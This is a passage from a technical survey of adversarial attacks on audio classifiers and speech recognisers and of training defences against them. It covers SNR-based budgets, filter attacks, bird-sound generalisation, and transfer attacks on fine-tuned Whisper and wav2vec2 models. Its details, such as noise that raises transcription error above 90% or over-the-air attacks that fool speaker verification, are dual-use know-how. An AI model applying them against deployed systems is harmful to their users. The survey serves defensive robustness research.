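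Changing the loss had a larger effect. The paper's own loss divides the margin between the true class and its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a large number does not weaken the attack. With this loss, the average under APGD fell to 48.53%. Evaluating with APGD and cross-entropy alone can therefore still overstate robustness by several points.

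An inner attack usually has far fewer than 100 steps, so APGD bases each step-size decision on fewer steps. By the published formula, a ten-step attack reaches its first checkpoint after three steps, and APGD keeps the step size unchanged only if all three raised the loss. Some later decisions depend on a single step. APGD may still spare the defender from tuning a step size for each dataset, but only a comparison with PGD training at the same number of steps would show whether it produces a more robust audio classifier.

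### From an SNR to an ℓ2 budget

Lu and colleagues argue that SNR is a more natural measure of noise in audio than a norm, and they show that an SNR corresponds to a particular ℓ2 budget for each clip. The derivation is short. The average power of a clip x with n samples is ‖x‖₂²/n, and the average power of the noise η is ‖η‖₂²/n. In the ratio of the two, n cancels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂² / ‖η‖₂² ) = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖η‖₂ )

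Solving for the noise gives

‖η‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−SNR/20)

An attacker who must keep the SNR at 30 dB or above has an ℓ2 budget of 10^(−1.5), or about 0.032, times the clip's own norm. Noise with exactly this norm has an SNR of 30 dB, and quieter noise has a higher SNR. After each step, the attack scales the noise down to this norm if it exceeds it.

The table compares two five-second clips of 110,250 samples each, first at the same ε and then at the same SNR. One is a siren with a root-mean-square level of 0.2, and the other is a distant cricket with a level of 0.004.

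| | Siren | Cricket |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the recording | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| ℓ2 norm of the recording | 66.4 | 1.33 |
| SNR of FGSM noise at ε = 0.002 | 40 dB | 6 dB |
| ℓ2 radius for an SNR of 30 dB | 2.10 | 0.042 |
| Noise level at that radius | 0.0063 | 0.00013 |

At ε = 0.002, the noise has a hundredth of the siren's level but half of the cricket's. Adversarial training with this budget would require the network to recognize the cricket under clearly audible hiss, while the attack on the siren would be very weak. Lowering ε to suit the cricket would leave the siren almost unchanged. Fixing the SNR instead makes the budget proportional to each sound's level, so the siren's budget is 50 times the cricket's.

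A fixed ε might therefore reduce clean accuracy on quiet clips, because the network has to fit examples in which noise hides much of the sound. This could partly explain why Lu and colleagues lost no clean accuracy, but testing it would require training networks both ways on the same clips.

The formula also puts attacks with different norms on one scale. An ℓ∞ budget equal to the noise level in the last row guarantees an SNR of at least 30 dB, because no sample can change by more than the budget. For the cricket, this budget is about four steps of a 16-bit file, so saving the clip could round away an attack at a much higher SNR. An ℓ2 attacker and an ℓ∞ attacker are not equally strong at the same SNR, because the ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the noise in a few samples.

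That freedom matters for short sounds. For example, a five-second clip might contain a dog barking for half a second at a level of 0.2 and otherwise be silent. The clip's norm is 21, so an SNR of 30 dB allows noise with a norm of 0.66. Spread evenly over the clip, this noise is a hiss at a level of 0.002, which the bark covers for only half a second. Concentrated in a tenth of a second of silence, it is a burst at a level of 0.014, which a listener would probably notice even though the SNR is still 30 dB.

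Some attackers face no limit relative to the recording. Someone who plays noise from a loudspeaker near a microphone can make it just as loud when a cricket sings as when a siren passes, so a fixed ε describes that threat better. The SNR is a better fit for someone who edits a file and wants nobody to notice.

Recent work on speech mostly uses the relative budget. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) runs PGD with ℓ2 budgets calibrated to SNRs from 0 to 40 dB, so that it can compare attacks with babble and competing talkers at the same SNR. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) replaces the ℓ∞ limit of an older attack with an SNR to compare several attacks fairly. *TransferBreaker* uses training noise with an SNR of 22 dB, against 27 dB in the main test, so the training noise has about 1.8 times the amplitude. The rationale is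 that training noise can be perceptible as long as performance on clean audio holds up.

### Cutting and mixing clips

Lu and colleagues also combined adversarial training with CutMix, which pastes part of one training example into another. It began as a method for images, where the label is shared between the two classes in proportion to the area each one covers. On sound, replacing one second of a four-second siren with drilling would give a label of 75% siren and 25% drill. The attack would then try to raise

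0.75 · L(x, siren) + 0.25 · L(x, drill)

where x is the mixed clip. They report that cutting and mixing improved robustness on UrbanSound8K.

Mixing probably helps because there are few recordings. Extra data has greatly improved adversarial training on images, and mixing turns a few thousand clips into many more combinations. The network also cannot rely on a single distinctive moment in a clip, because pasting in part of another clip may have removed it.

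Mixing clips can make the SNR budget too loose for the quieter sound. If one second of the cricket replaces a quarter of a four-second siren clip, the mixed clip has a level of about 0.17, nearly all of it from the siren. An SNR of 30 dB then allows noise with a level of 0.0055, which is louder than the cricket. The label is still 25% cricket, so the program would train the network to identify a sound that the noise may mask. Setting a separate budget for each part would avoid this.

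Models trained with mixed labels also need careful testing. Ma and colleagues attributed much of the imbalance that made attacks fail against feature scattering to softened labels, and CutMix softens labels too. CutMix may not have the same fault, because its labels, unlike uniformly smoothed ones, reflect what is in the clip. Still, a rise in accuracy under cross-entropy attacks would be more convincing if it held up under attacks that target each incorrect class in turn.

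### Whether the two results can be compared

Both studies of environmental sounds used UrbanSound8K. The loss was at least 6.89 points with FGSM training, and there was no loss with APGD, but the studies differed in too many other ways to credit the gap to the inner attack. A larger loss with FGSM is plausible, since on speaker identification Jati and colleagues' network lost 12 points with FGSM training and only 2 with PGD-10.

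The perturbation budgets have no common unit. Sallo and colleagues measured attack success using spectrogram perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 3. On a 128 by 128 spectrogram, that allows an average change of about 0.023 per cell, which is small but real if cell values run from 0 to 1 and negligible if they run from 0 to 255. The budget can't be converted to an SNR in either case, because the same change to a cell can represent very different amounts of sound.

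Some perturbed spectrograms do not correspond to any recording. To deal with this, earlier work on music, described in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019), kept the attacked log-mel spectrogram invertible and rebuilt the sound with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which estimates the missing phase. Running a waveform attack through the whole front end would be a more direct test, and doing so on an FGSM-trained and an APGD-trained network at the same SNR would settle the comparison between them.

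Sallo and colleagues made the fairly modest claim that adversarial training forces an attacker to use larger perturbations without making attacks impossible. Their six attacks of different kinds reasonably support this. Fooling rates above 90% show that the attacks mostly worked, although with no limit on the perturbation, any shortfall from 100% may point to gradient masking. The ratios would also be inflated if an attack worked less well against the trained network than against the undefended one, so 2.89 is best read as a high estimate.

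Lu and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that their model gains robustness without losing clean accuracy. Their abstract gives no figures for this, and how impressive it is depends on the SNR used in training. At 60 dB the noise has a thousandth of the recording's amplitude, so training on it would probably not reduce clean accuracy but would protect against very little. At 20 dB the same result would be impressive. It is possible, since *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics* (2025) even reports better clean performance on bird sounds.

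The trained network would also need tests beyond APGD, and AutoAttack would be a suitable minimum. It runs APGD with two losses and adds FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and Square Attack, which makes 5,000 queries without using gradients. Two of its attacks target nine wrong classes each, which covers every wrong class on UrbanSound8K but would leave 40 of the 49 untried on ESC-50.

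### Training against filters

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) attack the mel spectrogram with a filter that makes each frequency band louder or quieter by a constant factor for the whole clip. This resembles the effect of a different microphone or room. The attack starts with every factor at 1 and uses PGD to adjust each one between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. It can change only 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the network, whereas an ordinary spectrogram attack can change every cell.

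That was enough to cut accuracy sharply on ESC-50 and on two larger collections, one of spoken commands and one of musical notes. Dettmer and colleagues then trained PaSST, a transformer that reads spectrograms, against the filters at ten values of ε from 0.1 to 1. Training even at small values of ε made it much more accurate under attack but slightly less accurate on clean audio, a loss that was more noticeable at larger values. Robustness declined once the test ε exceeded the training ε. ESC-50 remained the easiest to attack, perhaps because it had only 1,200 training clips. Training took up to ten times as long on the two larger collections, so the computational burden that deterred Sallo and colleagues from using stronger attacks remains.

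The tests used the same attack as the training, and at ε = 1 this attack misses the worst case. The attacker may then set every factor to zero, which erases the spectrogram. Every clip would look identical to the network, so its accuracy on the 50 classes of ESC-50 could be at most 2%. Dettmer and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor a random search reliably found this filter against the networks without adversarial training. Any accuracy above 2% at ε = 1 therefore overestimates the worst-case accuracy, and nobody knows how much the attack misses at smaller values of ε.

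## Adversarial training for changed recording conditions

The filters that Dettmer and colleagues trained against also occur without an attacker, whenever someone changes the microphone or the room. Many users of audio classifiers are more likely to face such a change than an attack. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics* (2025), Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps with these changes. Their bird-sound classifiers, trained with the adaptation of TRADES mentioned earlier, did better on unattacked recordings from new places but remained easy to attack.

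### Clear training recordings, noisy test recordings

Heinrich and colleagues used BirdSet, a public benchmark. Its training recordings come from Xeno-Canto, an online collection, and typically contain one bird recorded clearly. Its test recordings come from outdoor sensors that pick up everything, including background noise and several birds at once. Seven test sets cover regions from the Amazon to Hawaii, with 21 to 132 species each. The researchers used an eighth set, from the Powdermill Nature Reserve in eastern North America, as a validation set to choose the attack budget.

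For each region, they trained models only on the species in that region's test set, so unfamiliar species cannot explain a low score. Their ordinary training already added background noise, changed the loudness, masked parts of the spectrogram and overlaid recordings on each other, so any gain from adversarial training is beyond what these common methods provide.

They compared two networks, each with about 88 million weights, roughly 400 times as many as the small speaker network of Jati and colleagues. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network whose last layer computes a score for each species from an embedding. AudioProtoPNet has the same convolutional layers but compares the embedding with 20 learned prototypes per species, so a user can see which sound patterns led to the answer.

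A five-second test clip may contain several species or none, so the main measure is mean average precision. For each species, we rank all clips by the model's score for that species. For each clip that contains the species, we calculate the share of clips ranked at or above it that also contain the species. The average of these shares is the species' average precision. If a species occurs in two clips and the model ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean average precision is the mean over all species, so rare and common birds count equally.

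### Attacks on the output and on the embedding

Both training attacks change each cell of the log-mel spectrogram by at most ε. The output-space attack raises the classification loss. The embedding-space attack ignores the labels and turns the embedding away from its clean value. The embedding has 8 × 19 = 152 positions in pitch and time, with a vector of 1,024 numbers at each. If z_p is the clean vector at position p and z′_p the attacked one, the attack raises

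D = (1/152) · Σ_p [ 1 − max( 0, cos(z_p, z′_p) ) ]

where cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With only two positions and cosines of 0.9 and −0.3, D would be (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55.

D is at its minimum at the clean recording, so it gives the attack no direction, as in feature scattering and ALR. Heinrich and colleagues compute the clean embedding first, then shift the network's weights slightly at random before computing the attack's gradient. The shifted network embeds the same recording slightly differently, so D has a nonzero gradient. The gradient's direction depends on the random shift, much as ALR's search depends on its random start, and a single step may miss the noise that would change the embedding most.

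Training then minimises

L( f(x), y ) + L( f(x + δ), f(x) )

where δ is the noise from a single FGSM step. This has the form of TRADES, with the classification loss in place of the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the second term.

The recipe also uses adversarial weight perturbation. After a warm-up of eight epochs, the program moves each layer's weights by up to 0.5% of their size in a direction that raises the loss, and computes the training update from the shifted weights. This favours weights that still work well after a small change. Ordinary training, the baseline in all the comparisons, used neither the noise nor the weight perturbation.

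### Scores on unattacked recordings

Without adversarial training, ConvNeXt scored 0.47 on the validation set and AudioProtoPNet 0.49. The table gives the scores after training at five budgets.

| Network and training attack | None | ε = 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, output | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ConvNeXt, embedding | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
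| AudioProtoPNet, output | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

These budgets apply to a spectrogram whose values have been divided by their standard deviation of 13.2. If the values are in decibels, as seems likely from that figure, the attack can change each cell by up to 1.3 dB when ε = 0.1, but by only 0.013 dB when ε = 0.001.

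Heinrich and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 and then evaluated on the seven test sets. The next table compares ordinary training with output-space training. The second column gives their estimate of how much each region's test recordings differ from its training recordings, measured as a distance between the two groups' embeddings from a third network, Perch v2.

| Test region | Distance | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, output | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, output |
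|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 10,925 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Europe | 8,724 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 7,945 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
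| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The means rose by 7.9% and 10.5% in relative terms. Embedding-space training gained less, with means of 0.39 for ConvNeXt and 0.41 for AudioProtoPNet.

The gains on the test sets are less than half of those on the validation set. Picking the best of five budgets cannot explain this gap, since even the worst budget gained 0.06 on the validation set. Adversarial training seems to help much more in some places than in others.

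The results of output-space training are less favourable for top-1 accuracy, the share of clips in which the highest-scoring species is present. Mean top-1 accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.57 for ConvNeXt and from 0.54 to 0.57 for AudioProtoPNet, but in the High Sierra Nevada it fell from 0.61 to 0.53 for ConvNeXt. Heinrich and colleagues trained every model five times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. They don't report how much the runs varied, so differences of 0.01 may well be chance.

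### Robustness to ten-step attacks

They tested robustness with PGD-10 from one random start and scored it as

exp( 1 − clean precision / attacked precision )

A model scores 1 if it keeps all its precision and 0.37 if it keeps half. The score rounds to 0.00 if it keeps less than about 16%. The table gives AudioProtoPNet's means over the seven test sets.

| Training of AudioProtoPNet | Output attack, ε = 0.01 | Output attack, ε = 0.1 | Embedding attack, ε = 0.01 | Embedding attack, ε = 0.1 |
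|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Embedding-space | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Output-space | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

Training at ε = 0.1 gave almost no protection against a ten-step output attack at the same budget, and the scores were already zero at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.01, a tenth of the training budget, there was some improvement, but the network still lost roughly two-thirds of its precision, scoring 0.15. ConvNeXt did slightly worse, at 0.10. FGSM training had failed in the same way on speaker identification.

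The embedding-space attack doesn't try to cause wrong answers, so the better score in the last column, 0.35, is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who does. Oddly, embedding-space training protected less well against embedding attacks than output-space training did. This could be because the single step is weak and its direction depends largely on the random weight shift.

Another test attacked AudioProtoPNet's explanations by trying to make part of the embedding resemble a randomly chosen prototype, which would give the user a false reason for the answer. After output-space training, a score combining the remaining precision with the stability of the embedding rose from 0.27 to 0.65 at ε = 0.1. So the training stabilised the prototypes considerably, but it did not stop an attacker from changing the answer.

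### Why clean performance can rise here and fall elsewhere

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on speaker identification. According to Heinrich and colleagues, earlier studies disagree on whether this loss is unavoidable. Some found a trade-off between clean and robust performance, mainly where training data was plentiful. Another argued that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if its output changes slowly around each input, which Lipschitz penalties are meant to produce. Early attempts at FGSM training on prototype networks for images had also sharply lowered clean performance.

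Differences between the training and test recordings probably explain the bird result. Suppose two species differ by 10 dB in one frequency band and by 1 dB in another, and all the training recordings were made with similar microphones. An ordinary network can use both differences. A new microphone that shifts the second band by 2 dB makes the 1 dB difference misleading, but the 10 dB difference remains useful. Adversarial noise of 1.3 dB per cell has a similar effect during training. It can reverse the 1 dB difference but not the 10 dB one, so the network learns to rely on the larger difference.

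Ignoring the small cue lowers accuracy on test recordings from the old microphones, where the cue is useful, but raises it on recordings from new ones, where sensitivity to small differences was already causing errors without any attacker. The speaker experiments tested on other recordings by the same readers from the same collection, so they could measure only the loss in accuracy.

Heinrich and colleagues offer some evidence for this. The Amazon recordings had the largest estimated distance from the training set and were among those that gained most. Across the seven regions, the rank correlation between distance and gain was 0.75 for embedding-space training and 0.43 for output-space training. With seven regions, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither is statistically significant. The validation set also fits the pattern badly, because it gained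 a lot despite a fairly small distance of 7,924. Heinrich and colleagues left it out because they had used it to choose ε. Including it would lower the two correlations to about 0.48 and 0.24.

The results at small budgets are a more serious problem for the explanation. At ε = 0.001, even a ten-step embedding attack barely changed the ordinary networks' precision on the validation set. Yet training against a one-step version of that attack raised ConvNeXt's score from 0.47 to 0.54, as much as any larger budget did. Noise of about 0.013 dB is also far smaller than the difference between two microphones. Much of the gain may therefore come from another part of the training procedure, with adversarial weight perturbation the obvious candidate.

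Training with the weight perturbation alone, and then with the noise alone, would settle this. Training with random noise of the same size would show whether the noise has to be adversarial. In speaker identification, the noise had to be adversarial to improve robustness, but the same may not hold for clean performance on new recordings.

If adversarial training works by removing fragile cues, it should also bring little gain, or even a loss, on familiar recordings. The experiment by Heinrich and colleagues comes close to testing this, since they set aside 20% of the Xeno-Canto recordings to choose between runs. If adversarial training raised precision on those recordings as much as on outdoor ones, it would just be a better way of training in general, and the change in recording conditions would have little to do with the gain.

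A third comparison would isolate the effect of the microphone from other differences between clear recordings and forest recordings, such as distance, background noise and overlapping birdsong. Research on acoustic scenes already does this. In *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation*, Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise places such as parks and trams, mostly from recordings by one device, and tested them on nine devices, three of which were simulated and absent from training.

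Their method applies a randomly chosen one of 66 measured microphone responses to each recording during training, without any adversarial attack. They combined this with Freq-MixStyle, which blends the frequency statistics of different recordings. For a convolutional network on one-second clips, accuracy on the three new devices rose from 48.3% to 59.3%, while accuracy on the main training device fell from 70.8% to 69.2%. If the explanation is correct, adversarial training should produce the same pattern, and a similar table for the bird classifiers would be the best evidence for it.

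Such a table should include random microphone responses as a competing method, because they are realistic and take little extra computation. *Improving Acoustic Scene Classification in Low-Resource Conditions* (2024) also uses both techniques, though it leaves very quiet clips unfiltered to avoid distorting them. Heinrich and colleagues used neither technique in their ordinary training.

### Letting an attacker choose the filter

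Dettmer and colleagues' approach combines the two ideas, since the perturbation is a filter but an attack selects it. Kośmider (2021), in *Spectrum Correction*, had used the same model, with one constant gain per frequency, to describe recording devices:

Ã(t, f) ≈ H(f) · A(t, f)

Here A is the true amplitude at time t and frequency f, Ã is the recorded amplitude, and H is the device's gain. Estimating H for each device and correcting for it raised a scene classifier's accuracy from 59% to 66% on one phone and from 61% to 72% on another. Constant gains therefore account for a good part of the difference between devices, although Kośmider notes that they leave out non-linear distortion and phase changes.

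At each step, the attack updates the gain hᵢ of band i by

hᵢ ← clip( hᵢ + α · sign( Σⱼ gᵢⱼ ) )

where gᵢⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the spectrogram cell in band i and frame j, α is the step size, and clip keeps the gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Ordinary PGD would take a separate sign for every cell. The sum gives all frames in a band one common direction, and the attack stops as soon as the classifier is wrong.

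As printed, this update uses the plain sum of the gradients, Σⱼ gᵢⱼ, which is not quite the gradient for the gain. Changing the gain alters each cell in proportion to its original value xᵢⱼ, so the chain rule gives Σⱼ xᵢⱼgᵢⱼ. For example, suppose a band has two frames, with values of 10 and 0.1 and gradients of −1 and 3. The plain sum is 2, so the attack raises the gain. The weighted sum is −9.7, so lowering the gain would have done more harm. An attack that used the weighted sum might find damaging filters that this one misses.

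Dettmer and colleagues point out that multiplying a spectrum by a filter is equivalent to convolving the waveform, which is how a real microphone behaves. This is true only before the logarithm is taken, because a microphone adds a constant to the log spectrum instead of multiplying it. The paper does not specify whether the attack applies the filter before or after the logarithm. The decibel equivalents of the budgets below assume that the gains apply to amplitudes before the logarithm. If the gains apply to energies, the figures would be half as large.

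| ε | Largest boost | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 dB | 0.9 dB |
| 0.5 | 3.5 dB | 6.0 dB |
| 0.9 | 5.6 dB | 20 dB |
| 1.0 | 6.0 dB | no limit |

Large budgets therefore allow much larger cuts than boosts. The attacker can silence a band but can boost it by at most 6 dB, whereas differences between real microphones include both boosts and cuts. A limit in decibels would treat the two equally and would exclude the filter that erases the whole recording at ε = 1.

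### Filter attacks compared with random filters

Dettmer and colleagues attacked two networks, the transformer PaSST and the convolutional network CNN14, which others had trained on a large collection of online videos. They retrained both on three datasets: ESC-50, SpeechCommands, which has 35 spoken words, and NSynth, which has about 306,000 notes from musical instruments. They trained five models for each combination of network and dataset. Even small filters caused the sharp drop in accuracy described earlier.

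They then compared the attack with a random search over filters in the same range. The attack found significantly more damaging filters in five of the six combinations, all except CNN14 on NSynth. This confirms that the summed gradients carry useful information despite the missing weights. It is hard to judge the size of the advantage because they do not report how many filters the random search tried.

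The result for random filters may be more relevant to someone who only wants to switch microphones, because people don't choose microphones to cause errors. But a random filter's gain may jump between neighbouring frequency bands, while a real microphone's response usually changes more smoothly. Accuracy on new devices could be higher or lower than either figure, and the experiment included no recordings from real devices to measure it directly.

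As the previous section described, adversarial training at ten budgets made PaSST much more accurate under these filters, but it slightly reduced clean accuracy and made training take much longer. The clean test clips came from the same datasets as the training clips, so the explanation above predicts a small drop. It is still unknown whether the adversarially trained networks do better on a new microphone. Dettmer and colleagues trained only one network per budget, so it is unclear how much the drop in clean accuracy would vary from run to run.

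PaSST may have little left to gain from such training. When Morocutti and colleagues tested it on ten-second clips, their combined method left its accuracy on new devices unchanged at 74.3%. They attribute this to PaSST's earlier training on online videos recorded with many different devices. On one-second clips, however, the same method raised accuracy on new devices from 55.9% to 59.2%.

### Changes that a constant filter cannot make

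Restricting the attacker to realistic filters leaves the attack far fewer values to search over, and the network doesn't have to give up accuracy to resist noise that no microphone would produce. Dettmer and colleagues suggest going further and allowing only filters that model particular devices or rooms. An evaluator could try all 66 measured microphone responses, which would take 66 forward passes per clip and no gradients. The lowest accuracy would then be exact for that set of microphones, rather than an upper bound that a better attack might lower.

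However, the training protects only against changes in the set. A constant gain cannot imitate an echo that lasts longer than one frame, because the echo smears sound into later frames. It also cannot add traffic noise or a second bird, or reproduce the distortion of an overloaded microphone. The Amazon recordings contain much of this, including heavy background noise and overlapping calls. Heinrich and colleagues list echo, differences between sensors and changing background noise as conditions that still need testing in the field, and propose combining adversarial training with augmentation designed for each.

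An attacker can also vary the filter over time. In *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering*, O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) attacked a speaker verification system with a separate 128-band filter for each of 63 frames, or 8,064 gains for four seconds of speech. They played the results through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop. All tested examples passed as the target speaker from 1 metre away, and 90% did from 3.5 metres.

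Their filters changed single samples by up to 0.23 on average, more than a hundred times the budget of 0.002 used in the speaker experiments. In 66% of comparisons, listeners still found the filtered speech closer to the original than speech attacked with noise hidden under louder sounds. Dettmer and colleagues trained their network against constant filters and did not test it against time-varying filters like these or ordinary additive noise.

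## Adversarial fine-tuning of speech recognisers

A speech recogniser outputs a sentence instead of one label from a fixed list, so accuracy is no longer a good measure. A transcript with one wrong word in twenty is still useful, but it would count as an error just like a transcript with no correct words at all. Researchers therefore use the word error rate (WER). They line up the recogniser's transcript with the correct one and count the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). If the correct transcript has N words,

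WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "turn of the chicken light now", it has made two substitutions and one insertion against five spoken words, so the WER is 60%. With enough insertions, the WER can exceed 100%. A WER measured under attack is a lower bound on the worst-case WER, whereas measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

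How far one error spreads depends on the recogniser. Whisper, a public multilingual recogniser, predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the tokens it has already produced, so one wrong token can disturb everything after it. *TransferBreaker*, an October 2026 paper on defending fine-tuned recognisers, gives an example in which a Portuguese sentence about a late train became a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. The output was fluent, so a reader would have no sign of the mistake. Recognisers trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), such as wav2vec2, predict characters for each short frame without using their earlier output. Their errors stay close to the corrupted sound, although their word error rate can still exceed 100% when they break single words into several fragments.

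### FGSM noise as training data for noisy speech

Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) were the first to use adversarial examples to train speech recognisers, in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*. They wanted to reduce errors in noisy places and with unfamiliar microphones, not to defend against attacks. Their network classified each frame of speech as one of about 2,000 small sound units, and a separate search turned these into words. Because the network was an ordinary classifier, they could apply FGSM without adapting it.

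For each batch, the training procedure updated the network on the original features, used the new weights to compute FGSM noise, and then updated the network again on the features with this noise added, keeping the same labels. The method was tested on Aurora-4, a collection of read newspaper sentences with simulated noise. The comparison recogniser also trained on noisy speech, but without FGSM examples.

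| Aurora-4 test recordings (Sun and colleagues) | WER without FGSM examples | WER with FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21% | 3.51% |
| Noisy | 6.08% | 5.84% |
| Clean, with channel distortion | 6.41% | 5.79% |
| Noisy, with channel distortion | 18.11% | 14.75% |
| Average over all recordings | 11.05% | 9.49% |

The word error rate fell most on the hardest recordings and rose slightly on clean ones, much as one would expect if the noise discourages reliance on fragile cues. On CHiME-4, which includes speech recorded in buses, cafés and streets, the rate on real recordings fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

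Sun and colleagues also compared FGSM noise with random-sign noise, a control missing from the bird-sound experiment. They added examples with each type of noise to a method in which a network trained on clean speech guides one trained on noisy speech. The method alone had a WER of 9.70% on Aurora-4. FGSM noise lowered it to 8.50%, but random-sign noise lowered it only to 9.48%. Both versions had the same number of extra training examples, so most of the gain came from the direction of the noise. The experiment included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether the training improved robustness to them.

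### Starting from a trained recogniser

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) report that full adversarial training has trouble converging on speech recognition. They instead took a recogniser already trained on clean speech and trained it further on PGD-7 examples, a method called adversarial fine-tuning.

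The attacks tried to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase. At ε = 0.01, five times the usual budget in the speaker experiments, fine-tuning combined with faint random input noise reduced the WER from 63.6% to 40.4% under PGD-7 and from 97.8% to 68.8% under PGD-500. The WER on clean speech rose by less than half a point. These figures come from only 100 recordings, but going from 7 to 500 steps had a large effect, so a short attack can greatly overstate how robust a recogniser is. On speaker identification, by contrast, going from 10 to 100 steps had lowered accuracy by only about 5 points.

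The defence was better at stopping the attacker from choosing the words than at keeping the transcript correct. Under PGD-500, the WER measured against the attacker's phrase rose from 40.7% to 91.1%, so the output had little in common with that phrase, but the recogniser still got most of the sentence wrong.

### Attacks computed on the public model

Many organisations take a public recogniser, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. An attacker who lacks those weights can use the public recogniser as the substitute model.

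Attacks had rarely transferred between older recognisers, but Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that they do transfer between recognisers that first learn general features from large amounts of unlabelled speech. They tried to make each recogniser output a chosen sentence, and measured success by how closely the output matched it, character by character. Between three models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, success ranged from 43% to 81%. Between two models trained from scratch, it was 19% and 23%, about what two unrelated sentences would score.

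*TransferBreaker* tests the untargeted version of this attack on four public recognisers: Whisper Medium, Whisper Large V3 Turbo, wav2vec2 Large XLSR and MMS 1B. The researchers fine-tuned each for four epochs on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. They tested on about four hours per language, with the 27 dB SNR budget described earlier. The attack converts this SNR into a separate ℓ∞ limit for each recording, which is about 0.0028 for a recording with a level of 0.063.

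After ordinary fine-tuning, the models had an average WER of 16.4% on clean speech, and noise computed on the public model raised it to 92.6%. Fine-tuning two of the models on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by only 4 to 5 points, to around 82%.

### Three sources of training noise

The paper compares three ways to generate noise for fine-tuning. All three use ten PGD steps with momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous step's direction.

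- **Base noise** uses the gradients of the public model, whose weights stay fixed.
- **Standard noise** uses the gradients of the model being tuned, as in ordinary adversarial training.
- **The mixture** picks at random, with equal probability, between base noise and hybrid noise, which combines the gradients of both models.

If g_b is the gradient from the public model and g_t the gradient from the tuned one, step j of the hybrid attack follows

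(1 − w) · g_b / ‖g_b‖₁ + w · g_t / ‖g_t‖₁, with w = 0.05j

The tuned model's weight grows from 5% at the first step to 50% at the tenth. The aim is to find noise that works on both models, since only such noise can transfer.

The mixture also includes a penalty. If h gives the output of the tuned model's encoder (the part that turns sound into internal features), h_b gives the public model's, and d is the number of values in that output, training minimises

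L(x, y) + 4 · L(x + δ, y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖h(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖₂²

where δ is the noise. The last term resembles a Lipschitz penalty without a target slope, here combined with PGD training. For wav2vec2 on Polish, it cut the estimated squared sensitivity of the features by about 90%, yet the WER under the transferred attack fell only from 26.5% to 24.8%. For Whisper Medium, the sensitivity fell by two-thirds and the WER from 28.4% to 24.2%. Large reductions in the slope of the features therefore brought fairly modest gains in robustness.

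### Error rates under three kinds of attack

The table averages the paper's results for Polish and Portuguese on three models, leaving out Whisper Turbo. The transfer attack uses the public model. The adaptive attack uses a surrogate, which the attacker trains from the same public base with the same defence but on audiobook recordings instead. The white-box attack uses the tuned model itself, and its averages also leave out MMS. The paper reports no adaptive or white-box results for ordinary fine-tuning.

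| Fine-tuning (*TransferBreaker*) | Clean WER | Transfer attack | Adaptive attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 91.4% | – | – |
| Base noise | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% | 65.6% |
| Standard noise | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% | 57.6% |
| Mixture | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% | 57.8% |

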